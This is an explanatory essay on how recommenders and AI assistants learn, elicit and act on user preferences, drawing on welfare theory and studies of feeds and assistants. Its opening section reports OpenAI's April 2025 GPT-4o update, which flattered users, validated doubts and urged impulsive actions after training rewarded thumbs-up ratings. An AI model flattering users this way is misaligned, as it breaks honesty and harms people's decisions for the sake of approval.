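On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, noticeably sycophantic. Its responses flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's explanation. During training, a model learns to produce responses that score well on several reward signals, which measure qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also found that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that it generally did.

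OpenAI tested the update before release. Automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt "slightly" off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users. It later called this the wrong decision. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, an account from earlier that week, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

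An update can be popular and still do harm. Suppose it makes 95 conversations out of 100 slightly more pleasant, each worth one unit of welfare to the user. In the other five, it encourages someone to make a serious mistake, which reduces their welfare by 30 units. If everyone rated the new version correctly, it would win by 95 votes to 5, but the total effect would be 95 − 150 = −55 units. A vote records which version someone prefers, but not how much is at stake. Some of the five might also vote for the new version because they haven't yet discovered their mistake.

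This episode shows that a model can do well on ratings, usage and direct comparisons, and its developer can still decide to withdraw it soon afterwards. It's unclear how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, because OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment.

### Popular films and rare favourites

People can also lose out because of the options a service shows them, even when they aren't misled and don't lack self-control. In *The Fault in Our Recommendations*, Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar (2024) study users who always choose the best option they are shown, unlike the people with two selves in Kleinberg and colleagues' model.

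On each visit, the service offers a user two items, and she picks one or does something else. Popular items are worth 1 to everyone, and doing something else is worth 0. These values are averages over visits, because a user's mood varies. Niche items are worth a lot to a few fans and −1 to everyone else. If one user in ten is a fan, the model sets a niche item's value to each fan at 9, so that its average value across all users is zero.

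If the two items have values v₁ and v₂, then

chance that she picks an item = (exp(v₁) + exp(v₂)) / (1 + exp(v₁) + exp(v₂))

expected utility = ln(1 + exp(v₁) + exp(v₂))

When a service offers two popular items, each user picks something 84% of the time and gets an expected utility of 1.86. If the service replaces one of them with a niche item, users who aren't fans of it pick something only 76% of the time, and their expected utility falls to 1.41. Fans pick something almost every time, and their expected utility rises to 9.

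The service can quickly identify fans from their choices. Nearly all fans choose the niche item on their first visit, compared with 9% of other users. Besbes and colleagues therefore propose starting everyone on a mixed pair and switching a user to two popular items once her choices lower the probability that she is a fan below its initial value.

When one user in ten is a fan, showing niche items to find the fans soon makes up for the engagement it loses, because fans who keep getting niche items use the service more. It may not when fans are rarer. With one fan in 1,000 users, making up for the lost engagement would take more than 600 visits per user. A company that wants to maximise engagement and won't wait that long would never show niche items to anyone. Besbes and colleagues prove that never showing them is always the best policy for engagement if fans are rare enough.

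But looking for fans lowers engagement only slightly if the company cares about the future. Calculations for the policy as fans become extremely rare show that engagement falls by 10.6% and average utility rises by 29.3% if the company cares only about the current visit. If each visit matters 99% as much as the one before, engagement falls by only 0.12% and average utility rises by 53.4%.

The size of the gain depends heavily on the assumption that the average value of niche items is zero however rare their fans are, which means that rarer fans must value them more. If one user in 1,000 is a fan, she must value them at 999, and almost the whole rise in average utility goes to her. If she valued them at 9, finding her would eventually raise the average by only about 0.4%. Her choices wouldn't reveal which figure was right, because she would pick the niche item nearly every time in either case.

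The researchers also ran simulations in which the service didn't know how much people valued either kind of item. It offered everyone a mix for a fixed number of visits, and then only the kind each person had chosen more often. When few people liked niche items, this again gave users much more utility for very little engagement. The exact percentages apply only to the model. The more useful lesson is that a service that offers several items at once can use one of them to try something new, because a user who dislikes it can choose another.

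### Three theories of a good life

These studies use different substitutes for welfare, including ratings, life satisfaction and the utility in a formula. Khosrowi and Beck (2026), in *Like It or Not*, argue that recommender research has no coherent account of what it should measure. Researchers usually justify recommenders by saying that these systems estimate people's preferences and find things that satisfy them. This assumes that satisfying preferences makes people better off. Khosrowi and Beck think the assumption relies on economic theories that decades of work in behavioural science and philosophy have undermined.

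Philosophers have three main theories of welfare, which Derek Parfit set out in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). According to hedonism, a person's life goes well to the extent that it feels good. According to desire theories, it goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. According to objective list theories, some things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them.

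Suppose a man asks an assistant about his plan to open a restaurant. The plan is terrible, but the assistant calls it brilliant, and he gives the reply a thumbs-up. A hedonist would say the reply has been good for him so far, though it may lead to misery later. An objective list theorist would probably say being so wrong about his prospects is already bad for him.

Even if welfare consists entirely of getting what we want, as desire theorists hold, a thumbs-up can be wrong about whether a user is better off. The man wanted a good plan, and he doesn't have one. Satisfying a desire means making the world the way the person wants it to be, which is different from making the person feel satisfied.

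People also want things that have little to do with their own welfare. In an example of Parfit's, a man meets a stranger with a serious illness and hopes she will recover. She does, but he never hears about it. His desire is fulfilled, but it is hard to believe that this makes his life go better. A woman may read about a distant war every night because she thinks she ought to know about it. A feed that learns this preference and shows her more about the war gives her what she wants but probably doesn't make her better off. She might also object if it showed her less to protect her mood.

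The usual way to improve the desire theory is to count only people's considered preferences. This works for the restaurant plan, since the man wouldn't want to go ahead if he knew the facts. It helps less with adaptive preferences, which may survive reflection, and it doesn't address the woman's sense of duty.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman argues in *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* (2012) that preferences can be good evidence about welfare, even though satisfying them isn't what welfare consists of. They are good evidence when people are choosing for their own benefit, have accurate beliefs and are good judges of what benefits them. This seems the most useful view for anyone designing a personalisation system, because we can partly check whether a particular user, making a particular kind of choice, is likely to meet those conditions.

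### Welfare without a true self

Economists have tried to judge welfare without a theory of what makes a life go well. *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009), by B. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel, proposes a way to do this using people's choices, even when those choices are inconsistent. Under their proposal, one option is unambiguously better for a person than another if she never chooses the second when the first is available.

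Suppose a woman picks documentaries over celebrity gossip in the afternoon and the reverse at midnight, but never picks a gambling stream when either is available. By Bernheim and Rangel's rule, documentaries and gossip are both better for her than the gambling stream. The rule doesn't rank documentaries against gossip, because her choices conflict and don't show which time of day should count.

They also allow an analyst to discard some choices as mistakes if other evidence shows that the person misunderstood the situation. For example, American visitors to Britain sometimes step into the road after looking only to the left, because they expect traffic from that side. Their stepping out isn't evidence that they want to be hit by a bus. An analyst could likewise ignore a thumbs-up from a user whom the assistant had just misinformed.

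The rule is cautious, but it may reveal very little about real users. If someone picks one option over another 99% of the time, with the exceptions occurring at random, there is a 63% chance that she will make the opposite choice at least once in 100 attempts. If the rule is applied literally, one stray click would leave the two options unranked. An analyst could set a lower bar, such as 95%, but would then be deciding how much inconsistency to allow. The rule also can't detect preferences that people's choices don't reveal. For example, a student who would rather nobody had TikTok may open it every evening because everyone else does.

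In *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* (2016), Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden argue that many behavioural economists picture a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychology. On this view, economists can recover the agent's true preferences by correcting for the person's errors. But, they argue, psychology gives us no reason to think that such an agent exists.

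"Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent" describes an imaginary cafeteria customer who has normal human feelings but unlimited knowledge, attention and self-control. He feels like having whichever food is at the front of the display, whether that is cake or fruit, and he isn't making a mistake in either case. Removing all his errors would not reveal a true preference between cake and fruit, because he doesn't have one that is independent of the display.

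A company designing a feed has to choose how to display the clips. If a man enjoys whichever comes first, football clips or cookery clips, the company can't use his true preference to decide which to put at the top. This is consistent with Bernheim and Rangel's basic rule, which would leave football and cookery unranked. It is a bigger problem for anyone who hopes to keep discarding suspect choices until only one ranking remains, and for the idea that everyone has a single set of considered preferences that could be found.

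The objection is stronger in some cases than in others. The man with the restaurant plan is mistaken about the facts, and correcting him would change his mind no matter where the assistant put the bad news. Many of the cases in *Who's in Charge?* are like his.

In *The Community of Advantage* (2018), Sugden himself proposes judging economic arrangements by the opportunities they give people rather than by how well they satisfy preferences. A video service would do well by this standard if people could easily find a documentary whenever they felt like one, whatever they usually watched. The standard avoids having to decide which of someone's moods reflects what they really want. But an opportunity is worth little to a person who has never heard of it, so someone still has to decide what to show people first.

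*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), by Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll and colleagues, questions whether AI systems should aim to satisfy preferences. People often form preferences by weighing values that they can't reduce to a single scale, such as loyalty to a friend and honesty with her. A ranking of outcomes leaves out the reasons behind it. The paper proposes that AI systems should instead follow standards that suit their social role, as we expect doctors to do even when a patient would rate them higher for doing something else. It also proposes that the people affected should agree on those standards.

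An assistant that comments on people's writing might follow the example of a good editor, who tells authors when a chapter doesn't work even if they would rather hear that it does. OpenAI already had a similar standard before its April 2025 update, in published rules that discouraged sycophancy, but it gave too much weight to what users liked when it trained the update and decided to release it. A company that sets such a standard therefore also needs to measure whether its models meet it.

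Standards like these don't replace preferences altogether. A good editor finds out whether an author wants the harshest criticism or would give up writing if she heard it, so an assistant that aimed to be a good editor would still have to learn about its user. The standard affects how the assistant uses what it learns.

### The case for learning from behaviour

Behaviour can be the best available guide to welfare even if it is imperfect. A service that didn't use it would still have to decide what to show people. It could show everyone the same thing, let experts choose, or make people configure everything themselves.

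ITIF argues that personalisation helps people mainly by reducing the time they spend searching, showing them things they would never have found, and saving them from having to repeat themselves. It reports that by 2020 people had spent more than 2.3 billion hours listening to Discover Weekly, a playlist that Spotify generates for each user, and that recommendations may drive as much as 35% of Amazon's sales. These figures show that people use recommendations a great deal, but compulsive use could also produce high figures, so they don't establish that users are better off.

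Some of the research that critics cite provides better evidence. The Twitter users in Milli and colleagues' audit said they wanted to see the algorithm's tweets slightly more than the newest ones, and those tweets made them happier as well as angrier. When Stray and colleagues replaced the platforms' rankings with five alternatives, two of their own and three from an expert-judged competition, users' experiences got slightly worse. The utility-aware policy in *The Fault in Our Recommendations* also learns entirely from behaviour. It serves users better than maximising engagement does because it collects more varied evidence about them and uses it differently.

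Another argument for following users' choices is that it respects them. A company that overruled those choices would need its own theory of what is good for users, and that theory might well be wrong. The woman who watches gossip at midnight may know that documentaries are more educational but want something easier after a long day.

Hausman's conditions suggest where behaviour is most trustworthy. A man who plays music while he cooks is choosing for himself, knows within seconds whether he likes a song and can skip it if he doesn't. After he has heard 500 songs, his skips are probably a better guide to what he enjoys than any expert. But if he asks an assistant whether to leave his wife, he may not learn for years whether the advice was good, and he will never know what would have happened had he ignored it. His thumbs-up that evening is much weaker evidence than a skipped song, although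 the company may record each as a single click.

Ignoring behaviour would also leave some users worse off, mostly those with unusual tastes. Popular films suit most viewers fairly well, so a service that gave everyone the same list would disappoint them only slightly. But the one viewer in 1,000 who loves something obscure might never know that it was in the catalogue.

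## Does asking people fill the gaps?

Asking people what they want can fill many of the gaps their behaviour leaves, but only if they know what they want and can put it into words. A viewer who loves obscure films, for example, could save a service a lot of guesswork by saying so. Assistants have made it easy to ask people about such preferences.

### Showing compared with telling

Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, tested how well people can explain their preferences to an AI. They asked 267 American adults to make 13 choices, each between two lotteries. Each participant then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices for them. Participants could look back at their choices while writing, and had a reason to write well because one of the AI's decisions might determine their bonus. Finally, participants made 13 new choices, which served as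 the test.

The researchers gave copies of the model Claude Opus 4.5 different information about each person and had them predict the new choices.

| What the AI received | New choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| Two of the person's easy choices | 68% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| An AI's description of the person's 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |

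The instructions improved on knowing nothing by six percentage points, and the choices by nine. Two informative choices were enough to match the instructions. Easy choices revealed little because one lottery was so clearly better that almost everyone picked it.

The problem was mostly what people wrote. Their instructions averaged 239 characters, while the AI's descriptions averaged 1,546 and worked about as well as the choices themselves. People with less orderly preferences had the most trouble. For example, someone might prefer a certain $30 to an 80% chance of $45, but prefer a 20% chance of $45 to a 25% chance of $30. This switch violates standard theory, because the second pair only divides both probabilities in the first by four. Many people choose this way, but few could state the rule they are following. For each extra reversal of this kind, predictions from instructions were 4.1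 points less accurate, and predictions from choices were 2.6 points less accurate.

Choices worked better for 46% of participants and instructions for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. Letting people decide which to use wouldn't solve the problem, because when the researchers asked participants to pick one, 56% of those who did better with one than the other picked the better one, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance.

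This is strong evidence that behaviour can tell an AI more than asking does, since people were paid to explain themselves well and their explanations still did worse. But everyone in the experiment could see both lotteries and was free to take either, and the session took about 27 minutes. The experiment therefore didn't test cases where people have never heard of an option, face a barrier to taking it, or change their minds over a year.

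The experiment also measured success by what people chose next. Suppose a woman takes more long shots than she would like, and tells the AI to avoid them. An AI that had seen her choices would predict her next long shot correctly, while one that followed her instructions would get it wrong. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that cases like this, where people's choices differ from what they say, need further study. They found that when choices and instructions implied different predictions, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 49%.

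People who do know what they want should still say so plainly. *Towards Natural Personalization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on long conversations with 100 invented users. The models generally followed preferences best when users stated them directly, and less well when users only hinted at them through metaphors, complaints or stories spread over several chats. They also did worse as conversations got longer. This fits the earlier finding that one sentence stating a change helped assistants more than rereading the event that caused it.

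### Asking about preferences people already have

If people leave things out of their instructions, an assistant can ask. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (Tsaknakis, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested four small models on three tasks. In one, the model played Twenty Questions. In the other two, it answered a question or summarised a text for a simulated user with up to three hidden preferences. In these tasks, the model could ask one question per turn for up to ten turns. It produced an answer after every turn, and succeeded once another model judged that the answer satisfied every preference.

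| Task | Average success | Range across models and topics |
|---|---|---|
| Twenty Questions, topic known | 82% | 62–95% |
| Twenty Questions, topic unknown | 40% | 7–97% |
| Answering a question, one hidden preference | 82% | 53–100% |
| Answering a question, three hidden preferences | 62% | 17–93% |
| Summarising a text, two hidden preferences | 77% | 53–93% |
| Summarising a text, three hidden preferences | 70% | 44–93% |

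With three hidden preferences, the models succeeded about 90% of the time on medical questions but only 17% to 50% of the time on shopping.

One simulated user wanted restaurants in Mumbai and avoided spicy food. GPT-4o-mini asked about cuisine, then formality, then dietary restrictions, which revealed the preference. Qwen2.5-7B asked which regions of India interested the user, then which dishes from that region, then whether any festivals were coming up, and didn't ask about dietary restrictions until its fifth question. Each question followed from the last answer, so the conversation got stuck on a detail.

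These models are old, and newer ones would probably ask better questions. The scores may also be too high, because a model that produces ten answers has ten chances to satisfy a preference by luck. On medical questions with three hidden preferences, Mistral-7B succeeded 93% of the time and needed 2.3 turns on average, so some of its answers probably met preferences it hadn't asked about.

In one variation, the model showed the user a draft summary each turn, and the user could comment on it instead of answering the question. Average success across the two models and three kinds of text in this test rose from 73% to 95%. Tsaknakis and colleagues doubt that many real users would put in this much effort. They may be too pessimistic, since saying "shorter, and more about the money" is often easier than answering an abstract question about style. But real people often lack the list of their own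 preferences that the simulated users had.

### Preferences that nobody has formed yet

A first-time hiker can tell a shopping assistant her size and budget, but not what lug depth she wants. She doesn't know that lugs are the ridges on a boot's sole, or that their depth affects where she can safely walk. She has no preference about lug depth, so listening to her more carefully won't reveal one.

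Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, built a model of such users called CoPref. It borrows a distinction from economics between three kinds of product feature:

- **Search features**, such as price, which a person can give a preference about as soon as someone asks.
- **Experience features**, such as a neckline, which she needs to see examples of first.
- **Credence features**, such as whether a fabric is viscose or lyocell, which she needs someone to explain.

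The simulated user starts with a list of only a few features that she has opinions on. A question can add a search feature to the list, an example can add an experience feature, and an explanation can add a credence feature. At the end, she judges the products only by the features on her list.

The researchers asked 25 people about ten features of a sweater. Even for a sweater, everyone asked for examples or an explanation at least once. They could state a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples and 75% of the time after reading an explanation. People needed help with different features. The sample was small and mostly young, and someone who has just read an explanation may type an answer without having a settled preference.

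The researchers then used the model to build CoShop, a test for shopping agents. It has 100 simulated customers each for fashion, films and books, based on real people's purchases or ratings. An agent talks to a customer for up to five turns, searches a catalogue of tens of thousands of items and recommends five. It succeeds only if the customer picks one particular item, which the real person had bought or rated highly. The best success rates were 56% for fashion (GPT-5.2), 46% for films and 20% for books (both GPT-4.1 mini).

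The agents struggled more with learning a customer's preferences than with searching. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94% of the time when it received all of her preferences at the start, but only 28% of the time when it had to learn them by talking to her. GPT-5.2's success rate fell by about half, from 57% when customers could answer any question to 28% when they needed examples or explanations for some features.

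The agents kept asking questions anyway. GPT-5.2 typically asked nine per conversation, and used a fifth of them to confirm something the customer had already said. None of the five models volunteered technical explanations. They showed examples, but mostly described them using features the customer already knew about. In 35% of GPT-4.1 mini's conversations, the customer asked for more detail about an item and got the same features again.

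Customers who had learned little were also bad at recognising the right item. GPT-5.2 included it in 65% of its fashion recommendations, but customers picked it only 56% of the time. When Saracay and colleagues replaced the agents' descriptions of items with complete ones, GPT-4.1 mini's average score rose from 36% to 46%.

Giving the agents a customer's purchase history didn't help. GPT-4.1 mini's average score fell to 24%, and its customers ended up with opinions on 28% of the relevant features instead of 44%. The model may have relied on the history when it should have been teaching the customer.

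The exact scores shouldn't be taken too seriously, because a real customer might be delighted with a boot that wasn't the designated one. The researchers also used purchase histories to decide which features needed explaining, with some strange results. For instance, every simulated reader needs an explanation before she can have a preference about a book's author, which may be one reason the scores for books were so low.

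CoPref also fixes in advance what the customer will want once she understands a feature, so an agent can fail to teach her but can't mislead her. A real assistant has to choose what to mention when it explains lug depth. If it mentions grip on mud but not comfort on pavements, it will help create the preference it then records.

*AcCoRD* (2026), a newer test of shopping agents, includes preferences that come up only when a customer encounters an unusual option. It also includes wishes that no available product can satisfy, so the customer falls back on something else. An assistant that remembered only the purchase would have no record of the original wish. Someone who had learned to expect little and asked only for the fallback would never mention the wish at all.

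### Training a feed on purpose

People also try to tell recommenders what they want by changing how they behave. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) gave 750 people a music player that chose songs at random. Before the second of two sessions, the researchers told some participants that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, told others that it would give more weight to how long people listened, and told the rest nothing. Participants told about likes and dislikes rated 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for those told about listening time.

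Some of the first group may have been doing what they thought the researchers wanted. That explanation is less convincing for the second group, who rated three fewer songs than people who had been told nothing, although nobody had mentioned ratings to either group. Half of the participants also expected personal recommendations at the end. They rated more songs and skipped through them faster, which suggests they were giving up some enjoyment to train the algorithm.

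Nearly half of the participants said they did similar things on real platforms. Some used private browsing or kept separate accounts for different moods, and some ignored things they liked because they didn't want to be flooded with more. A listener may therefore skip a song because she dislikes it, or because she likes it but doesn't want fifty others like it. Software that always treats a skip as dislike will be wrong about the users who are trying hardest to guide it.

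*The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) calculates how much patience this takes. Suppose a woman wants calm music while she works. A calm track is worth 10 units to her, and a song by her favourite singer is worth 8 because it distracts her. But the singer's song keeps her listening for twice as long, so a service that maximises engagement plays it.

She can refuse the singer's songs to show what she wants. In the simplest case, one refusal is enough. It costs her 8 units, and then she gains 2 units from each calm track she hears instead. She breaks even after four calm tracks, so she has to think at least five tracks ahead for the refusal to be worthwhile. In general,

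critical horizon = value of the better item / (value of the better item − value of the tempting item)

which here is 10 / (10 − 8) = 5. If she doesn't look that far ahead, she will keep listening to the singer, and the service will keep getting evidence that this is what she wants. If the singer's songs were worth 9 units, she would have to think ten tracks ahead. Steering the service takes the most patience when the two options are close in value, although she also has less to gain from it.

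A button for showing disinterest makes this easier, even if pressing it is a small nuisance, say a loss of 1 unit. She can now press it and still listen to almost half of the singer's songs without causing the service to play more of them. Her initial loss falls from 8 units to about 5, and the critical horizon falls from five tracks to 3.5.

Shirali assumes that users know what everything is worth to them and that the algorithm understands their strategies perfectly. Real feeds may require many refusals, which would make the burden heavier. If enough other users want calm music at work, the woman can steer the service without much foresight, but if most really do want the singer, she has to work to distinguish herself from them.

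### When a group can do what one person can't

*Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026) studies users who try to change what a recommender learns about other people. Collaborative filtering often reduces everyone's ratings to a few broad patterns of taste and discards the weakest ones. Suppose 100 readers like the same four popular books, and nine others like the same four niche books. If each like counts as 1, the strength of a pattern is the square root of its number of likes, which is 20 for the popular books and 6 for the niche ones. If the software discards every pattern weaker than 8, it will recommend popular books to all 109 readers.

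If one of the nine exaggerated by making her ratings count double, the strength of the niche pattern would rise only to 6.9. If all nine did this, it would reach 12 and the software would keep the pattern.

Fedorova and colleagues mostly consider how the majority can help. Readers of popular books can deliberately engage with a niche book so that the recommender stops discarding the minority's taste. They have to do this enough for the recommender to pick up the pattern, but not so much that it classifies them as niche readers and gives them worse recommendations. The method works best when the two groups have very different tastes and the recommender has explored too little to learn what the minority likes.

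The researchers tried this by simulating a campaign with data from the book site Goodreads, in which 80% of the readers who mainly liked popular books promoted ten niche ones. Recommendations for the niche readers improved a lot, and overall accuracy barely changed. Few real campaigns could recruit 80% of any group, but trying to influence other people's feeds doesn't seem to be rare. In a survey of 100 people who use such platforms, 32 said they had done it.

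The organisers of a protest campaign need to know what to promote, so they can help readers whose taste the software has missed but not people whose taste nobody has noticed. A platform that makes money from engagement may also gain from the protest, because the protesters click on things they would otherwise have ignored.

### Do the buttons work?

Most feeds offer a simpler way to complain, which is to mark a post as "not interested". In interviews for *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025), 21 participants said they had done this, far more than had blocked or reported anyone. Some found that the platform responded slowly or not at all.

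They may have been right. In 2022 Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, tested YouTube's controls with 22,722 volunteers and concluded in *Does this button work?* that the controls mostly don't work. "Don't recommend channel" cut unwanted recommendations by 43%, the dislike button by 12% and "not interested" by 11%, according to The Independent's *YouTube's 'dislike' button has minimal impact on algorithm, researchers say*.

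YouTube replied that Mozilla had misunderstood the controls. A spokesperson quoted by Mezha.Media said that the controls don't filter out whole topics or viewpoints, because this could create echo chambers, and that "not interested" removes only one video. That explains the low figure, but it doesn't make the button any more useful to someone who is tired of a topic. Someone who clicks "not interested" under a video about a war might be rejecting that video, the channel or all news about the war, and YouTube can't tell which from a single click.

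TikTok responded much more strongly in a 2026 audit, but not for long. Northeastern Global News (2026) reports that researchers at Northeastern University wanted to check complaints that the app goes back to showing people what they have rejected. They ran 90 automated accounts on the live app, with videos about cooking, fitness and sports betting. Selecting "Not interested" cut unwanted videos by about 84%, and skipping cut them by 48%, according to Shopifreaks' *TikTok’s ‘not interested’ feedback cuts unwanted videos 84% but only briefly* (2026). But the videos gradually came back unless an account kept rejecting them, and even brief renewed engagement undid the effect.

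It makes sense for platforms to forget some old complaints, since people's tastes change and they rarely go back to cancel them. But this works badly for someone trying to stop gambling. He has to keep rejecting betting videos, and one lapse can undo weeks of effort. The platform treats the lapse as newer evidence of what he wants, although his rejections are probably better evidence.

### Telling a feed in words

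*Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) points out that most tools for controlling feeds only remove things, although users overwhelmingly want more say. Some platforms now let people ask for things too. In December 2025 Instagram launched "Your Algorithm", which shows users the topics Instagram infers they care about and lets them type in what they want to see more or less of. It began with short videos and reached the Explore page in April 2026, according to Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm*, and has since come to the main feed. Meta's *User Control* also lists a similar feature, "Dear Algo", and custom feeds on its app Threads.

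These settings could fix some of the problems with buttons. Typing "less about the war, but keep the local news" is much clearer than a click. But there seem to be no independent tests of whether the new settings work, and no public figures on how many people use them. A trade journalist at Social Media Today makes the plausible prediction that most people won't use them, as with earlier privacy and security settings. The journalist also argues that Instagram has a reason not to mind, because recommended videos drive its growth in engagement.

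Research on the social network Bluesky suggests that effort isn't the only obstacle. In two studies of *PILOT* (2025), a system that lets people design their own feeds, participants switched between reacting quickly as they browsed, setting explicit rules and making requests in plain language. More powerful controls didn't always feel like more work. It mattered whether people could see what the system had recorded about them and check that their changes had an effect.

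A list of inferred topics helps most with mistakes that people can recognise. The father who plays golf only because he loves his son could see "golf" on the list and delete it. The man who would love choral singing would see nothing wrong with his list, and it wouldn't occur to him to type in "choirs".

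## How should a system act on preferences it cannot learn?

A man who would love choral singing won't type "choirs" into a settings page, so his music app has to choose songs without knowing he would love it. The app can act on its best guess, ask him a question, offer a variety of songs, or give him what it gives everyone. The right choice depends on how likely the guess is to be wrong, how bad a mistake would be for him, and how much a question would bother him.

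### When to ask

Asking is worthwhile when

chance that the guess is wrong × cost of acting on a wrong guess > cost of the question

Suppose there is a 20% chance that a listener won't want the next song. Skipping it would take her five seconds, so guessing would take an average of one second of her time. Answering a question would take four seconds, so the app should play the song without asking.

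Suppose an assistant is about to book a non-refundable $400 hotel room, and there is a 5% chance that the room will be useless because the user can't manage the steps. The expected cost of guessing is $20. Answering a question would take her 20 seconds, which is worth 10 cents if she values her time at $18 an hour. The assistant should ask, even though its guess is much less likely to be wrong than the music app's. It should skip the question only if the chance of a mistake is below 1 in 4,000.

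The rule assumes that the user can answer. If her answer would prevent only half of the mistakes, the question is worth half as much. Asking a first-time hiker about lug depth might prevent none.

Offering several options can be better than either guessing or asking. Suppose someone has a 60% chance of wanting Thai food, a 30% chance of wanting Italian and a 10% chance of wanting something else, and getting no suitable suggestion causes him 10 units of inconvenience. Suggesting only Thai causes an expected 4 units. Adding an Italian restaurant reduces that to 1, plus perhaps 1 for reading the second suggestion. If answering a question would cause 3 units, offering both restaurants is the best choice, with a total of 2.

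Sometimes it is better not to personalise at all. Gillian Brockell kept seeing advertisements for expectant mothers after her son was stillborn. If such an advertisement does 500 units of harm to a bereaved mother and 1 unit of good to any other woman who sees it, it does more good than harm only if fewer than 1 in 501 of the women who see it are bereaved. Asking women whether they have lost a baby would be cruel, so the company could show everyone ordinary advertisements until they sign up for baby products.

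The rule is hardest to apply when the system gives a high probability to a false conclusion. After ten Fridays of takeaways, the food app calculated only a 0.02% probability that the wheelchair user loves restaurants, although she does. If it relied on that figure, it would almost never ask her. Designers therefore need an independent estimate of how often the app is wrong, which they could get by asking a random sample of users about conclusions it treats as settled. If 50 out of 1,000 such conclusions are false, the app should assume a 5% chance of error, whatever probability it calculated.

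### When using a preference is the mistake

An assistant can know a preference and still be wrong to use it. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who likes music with a strong rhythm and asks for something to help them sleep. The assistant recommends fast tracks. Researchers call this error over-personalisation.

Feng and colleagues tested whether four models could tell when a stored preference was irrelevant to a request. People got this right 86% of the time. The models scored between 6% and 38%, with GPT-5 at 12%, even though the prompt included an instruction to consider whether each memory applied.

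Newer models seem better at judging relevance than at acting on it. In *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure*, Jang, Jun and Lee (2026) asked four open models whether to apply or suppress each preference. On stated preferences from Feng and colleagues' dataset, the models correctly suppressed 74% to 81% of the irrelevant ones. On another dataset, Google's Gemma 4 31B suppressed 99%. But when Gemma had to write the response, it used those preferences, scoring 9.4 for leakage on a scale from 1 to 10.

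To find out why, Jang and colleagues measured how strongly the models leaned towards applying each preference:

score = log(probability of "apply") − log(probability of "suppress")

A positive score means the model favours applying the preference. Telling a model that it would also have to write an answer raised the scores of relevant and irrelevant preferences alike, by an average of 0.3 to 5.2 depending on the model and dataset. Suppose a relevant preference scores 2 and an irrelevant one scores −1. If both rise by 1.5, the model will favour applying both, although it still ranks the relevant one higher.

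This suggests a simple fix, subtracting the average shift before the model decides. With this correction, the smallest model suppressed 71% of irrelevant preferences on one dataset, up from 15%. Another fix is to have the model decide which preferences apply in a separate step, before the prompt mentions writing an answer. That cut Gemma's leakage score from 9.4 to 1.1 on one dataset, and Gemma used relevant preferences just as well. On Feng and colleagues' stated preferences, the score fell only from 8.3 to 5.2.

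Feng and colleagues' method compares the user's request with what the user would probably have written if they had wanted the assistant to use the preference. For example, someone who wanted energetic music at bedtime would probably have said so. They report that the method resolved about 80% of a set of failures from a commercial assistant. But a plain prompt already handled every preference correctly in 48% of those cases, compared with 73% for their method.

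Personal information can also make an assistant leave out good advice. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, combined 100 requests for advice with 50 user profiles. For each request, they pooled the models' answers into a list of about 20 options and identified which would be useful to each user. Without personal information, the 13 models mentioned 81% of the useful options on average. That fell to 55% with access to past conversations, 43% with a profile and 40% with both. The options the models left out varied with users' gender, age and physical health.

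Some of this loss may be harmless, since many people would prefer five well-chosen suggestions to fifteen. The size of the loss is also uncertain, because Wang and colleagues found in a separate analysis of a smaller sample that a profile reduced the share of useful options by only about 5.5 percentage points, which is hard to reconcile with the main result.

Asking the models to consider whether they needed the personal information before answering worked well against irrelevant remarks about the user. On a scale where 100 means no such remarks, Claude Haiku 4.5's score rose from 16 to 91. But the share of useful options that the five models in this test mentioned rose only from 35% to 43%, far below the 81% they reached without personal information. An assistant can stop mentioning a user's age and still leave out options because of it.

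One remedy that seems worth testing is to write the general answer first and use the profile only to reorder it. A 70-year-old who asked about new hobbies would then still see climbing, but further down the list.

### Matching the design to the gap

Memories that expire or prompt a check are mainly a remedy for unsignalled changes. The man who asked for short answers in 2025 and has forgotten about it needs his assistant to bring it up. How often should it do so? If it checks every T years, a change goes unnoticed for T/2 years on average, so

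yearly cost ≈ c/T + r × L × T/2

where c is the cost of the question, r is the chance per year that the preference changes, and L is the yearly cost of following an outdated preference. The cost is lowest when T = √(2c/(rL)).

Suppose a user has asked for short answers, and there is a 10% chance each year that he stops wanting them. Following the old instruction after that would waste 30 minutes of his time a year, and asking whether he still wants short answers takes ten seconds. The assistant should then ask about every four months. But if it stored a hundred preferences like this, it would ask him 300 questions a year. It should therefore save its questions for preferences where a mistake would be serious, and let minor ones expire.

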